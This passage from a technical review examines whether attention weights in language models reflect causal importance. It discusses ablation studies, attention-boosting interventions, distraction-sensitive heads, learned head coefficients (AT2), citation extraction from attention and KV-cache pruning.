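| older blocks | MLP | 0.083 | −0.19 |

In both parts of the layer, the source with the most weight was not the one whose removal had the largest effect. The MLPs gave the token embeddings less than half as much weight as the current block, but removing the embeddings did five times as much damage as removing the current block. The last completed block had nearly a tenth of the weight, and removing it had no detectable effect, although other sources may then have supplied the same information.

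Javadov describes this as a sharp dissociation between weight and causal importance. That seems too strong, because the rank correlation across the eight rows is 0.74, and the four rows with the largest weights also have the four largest losses. But the weights did not show which source mattered most. Eight points from one trained model can't support a much stronger claim.

For comparison, Javadov loaded a standard model into the same code. The code also reported weights over depth for this model, with 84% on the current block, but a fixed formula produced them, so they were the same for every input. Software can therefore report weights that are numerically correct but reflect nothing the model has learned.

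### Moving attention on purpose

The most direct test of whether the amount of attention matters would be to change that amount while leaving everything else in place. None of these experiments does this. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* attempted it in July 2026. To test whether prepositions, articles and punctuation relay context to later words, it added a constant of up to 2 to their attention scores in every head and layer.

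With the largest constant, the average weight on these tokens at a distance of five rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. These increases of 0.0018 and 0.0027 are 16% and 24% of the original weights.

GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by 1.6 percentage points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got 0.3 points worse at 40 to 90 tokens. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but that figure comes from two runs. The paper concludes that attention largely reflects the computation without controlling it, and that function words matter because of the information in their vectors.

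That conclusion is uncertain for several reasons. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its term in the softmax by 7.4. If the other scores stay the same, this raises a token's weight by only 16% when the boosted tokens already hold 84% of the attention. If they held less, the intervention moved less attention than it should have. The paper checked the shift only at a distance of five tokens, but most of its null results are for longer distances. The reported degradation points may not measure predictions, because the method section defines degradation as a percentage only for the decline of attention with distance. Function words also aren't evidence tokens, so a null result for them is weak evidence about attention to a passage that holds the answer.

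A separate experiment compared models on retrieval, using prompts that contained four facts about invented names and requiring the model to rank the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%, after their average attention had fallen by 82% and 90%, respectively. The model that kept more of its attention therefore retrieved better, although the paper presents the results as the opposite of what declining attention would predict. A stronger objection to attention as a measure is that both models improved from about 36% as the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, while their attention fell. That comparison is confounded, however, because the facts were also further apart in the longer prompts.

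*The Intrusion Pathway* found larger effects by intervening on a few selected heads. Kukreja and colleagues studied how an irrelevant sentence, such as "Computers are useful", makes a model less likely to complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". The attention of one group of middle-layer heads, which they call relational readers, seemed appropriate. These heads gave 19–27% of their attention to the right answer when a helpful sentence stated it, and about 1% to unrelated filler.

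But these heads also attended strongly to any word of the right type, such as "Madrid" in a sentence that had nothing to do with capitals. High attention from them therefore indicates that a passage contains a possible answer, not that it supports one. A researcher who measured their evidence mass only on passages with the right answer would find it high and might mistakenly conclude that the heads detect evidence.

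Kukreja and colleagues then intervened on all heads in the middle third of the network. Blocking the final position's attention to the irrelevant text raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17. Replacing the same heads' outputs with those from a run without the irrelevant text had a much larger effect, recovering between 41% and 90% of the lost logit in four of the five models. In the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, the replacement made no clear difference when the irrelevant text was long. The irrelevant text evidently changed these heads' outputs, but mostly not through the final position's attention to it, so judging its influence by blocking that attention would have missed most of the effect.

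A different group of heads, which they call intrusion heads, responded when attention to the irrelevant text was blocked. They found these heads by scoring each head on its attention to the irrelevant text multiplied by the drop in its direct contribution to the right answer. The heads contributed less to the right answer's logit from the words of the question, while the irrelevant text contributed almost nothing, positive or negative. Part of the explanation could be that attention to the irrelevant text leaves less weight for the question, and blocking it returns that weight.

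On four benchmarks with added distracting text, blocking attention to the context in about ten of these heads recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. The researchers chose the heads using simple factual questions, excluded any that also retrieve useful information, and kept the same selection for the benchmarks. Blocking 20 heads, including some that also retrieve useful information, recovered only 31%. So changing attention can change behaviour substantially, but attention weights alone aren't enough to find the right heads.

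### Learning how much each head's attention counts

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use interventions to learn which heads to trust. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and scores a source $s$, which can be a token, a sentence or a longer passage, by a weighted sum:

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,m_{\ell h}(s).$$

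Here $m_{\ell h}(s)$ is the evidence mass on $s$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$, averaged over the tokens of the response. Plain averaging is the special case where all coefficients are equal.

The coefficients come from ablations:

1. Take 2,000 examples, each with a context and a response that the model wrote.
2. For each example, hide a random half of the context's tokens from every head and layer, and record the probability of the same response. Repeat this 32 times.
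3. Predict each result by adding up the scores of the tokens that stayed visible.
4. Adjust the coefficients until the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities, after a logit transformation.

Suppose one head gives three sentences attention weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.05, 0.7 and 0.05. Suppose also that removing the first sentence changes the answer, but removing either of the others doesn't. Averaging the weights across the two heads gives 0.33, 0.40 and 0.08, so the second sentence ranks highest. If the first head instead has a coefficient of 1 and the second a coefficient of 0, the first sentence ranks highest.

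Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new response then takes no ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with plain averaging, gradients, and a separate linear model fitted to up to 256 ablations of each example. In one test, they removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how far the response's log-probability fell. In another, they measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities under random ablations.

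AT2 consistently beat plain averaging and gradients, and it performed about as well as the linear model with a substantial number of ablations per example. This held even on Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging worked poorly. Ablation methods needed at least 32 runs for similar results, whereas AT2 took less than half the time of a single run, even when it had to recompute the attention weights from hidden vectors.

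Averaging evidence mass over heads without weights therefore loses information that the individual heads contain. The amount lost depends on the model, so a difference in average evidence mass between two models may reflect only how many irrelevant heads each average includes. The coefficients seem to describe something stable about the heads, because those learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task under test, and those learned on single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

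AT2's use of attention is compatible with the correlation of 0.01 in Laya, where Khan and colleagues asked whether heads with more attention on the names matter more. AT2 uses ablations to decide which heads to rely on, then uses attention to rank the passages. A head's attention can be a poor sign of its own importance but still help show which passage influenced the response once that importance is known.

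AT2 gives each head one coefficient for all inputs, so it can't represent a head whose attention supports the answer in one prompt and counts against it in another. Like evidence mass, it misses clauses that matter only in combination. Hiding half the context also leaves gaps between the visible tokens, which can disturb a model for reasons unrelated to the missing content.

### Citations from selected heads

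Other researchers calibrate attention so that it can be used to attach citations to an answer. *Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous conference submission, looks for a single head whose attention can supply the citations. The model answers questions about 200 long documents, and a separate text encoder matches clauses in each answer to the most similar evidence sentences. A head scores well if its most attended token usually falls inside the matching sentence while the model writes the clause. It loses points if its attention concentrates on one sentence while the model writes a clause that has no match.

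The best head then provides the citations for new answers. For each clause, the method adds up the head's attention on each source sentence and rescales the sums to total one. The result is each sentence's evidence mass. The method cites every sentence with more than half the highest mass, but gives no citation if the attention is too spread out. On LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of questions about long texts, the method reached an F1 of 82.7 to 86.4 out of 100, depending on the model, and did better than asking models to write citations themselves.

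Those scores measure whether GPT-4o judges that the cited sentence supports the clause, not whether the model used the sentence. A model might write a fact it knows from training while attending to a sentence that confirms it. The citation would be correct even if deleting the sentence didn't change the answer. To test use, the researchers would have to alter the cited sentences and check whether the answer changes more than when they alter other sentences.

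Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, choose a layer instead of a head. They average the attention of all heads in one layer just above the middle of the network and, for each token in the answer, keep the two prompt tokens that receive the most attention. They also combine the results for words that belong to the same statement, because a left-to-right model generates "one" in "one million dollars in 2012" before the year is available as context. The full method identified the passage marked by human annotators more often than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 was right for 90.6% of answer spans on one dataset and 62.1% on another.

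If the attention weights of the model that wrote the answer aren't available, Ding and colleagues use those of an open model that reads the same text. They report that this works reliably and propose it even for answers written by people. Attention from a model that didn't write the answer can't show what the writer used. The method's success suggests that attention is good at matching statements with the passages that support them. This makes it useful for checking an answer, but it doesn't show how the model produced the answer.

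### Dropping tokens from memory

H2O and SnapKV save memory by using accumulated attention to choose which tokens' keys and values stay in the model's cache during generation. *Attention Degradation* warns that these methods may discard tokens that still matter, because it argues that a token's importance depends on what the model has computed in its vector. The paper didn't test this by dropping tokens from a cache.

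The objection goes too far if it means that attention is irrelevant to what can safely be dropped. Once a token is in the cache, later positions can get its information directly only by attending to it. Dropping it has the same effect on a head as blocking it, so the formula from *The Intrusion Pathway* applies. Let $a$ be the weight that the current query would have given to the dropped tokens. Let $\bar v_D$ and $\bar v_K$ be the attention-weighted averages of the projected values of the dropped and kept tokens. The head's output then changes by

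$$a\,(\bar v_K - \bar v_D).$$

If no projected value is longer than $V$, the change is at most $2aV$. With $a = 0.01$ and $V = 3$, the bound is 0.06. Low attention therefore guarantees a small direct effect on that head, as long as the values aren't unusually long. The effect can also be small when attention is high, because the change is zero if the two averages are equal.

However, accumulated attention describes the past, while $a$ refers to the attention the tokens would receive in future. A clause that has received little attention so far may hold the answer to the next question. Small changes can also add up over many heads and layers. A fair test would compare dropping tokens with low accumulated attention to dropping the same number at random, and measure how much the answers change when later questions ask about the dropped material.

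Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran a related test in which they removed passages from the prompt instead of the cache. HotpotQA questions need facts from two passages, and the prompt contains several others that don't help. The researchers scored the passages, removed the lowest-scoring ones and had the model answer again. Across 4,000 questions, pruning by AT2 scores improved the answers more than pruning by average attention did. Removing passages from the prompt is a stronger intervention than dropping them from the cache, because the cached vectors of the remaining tokens may still contain information from the dropped passages.
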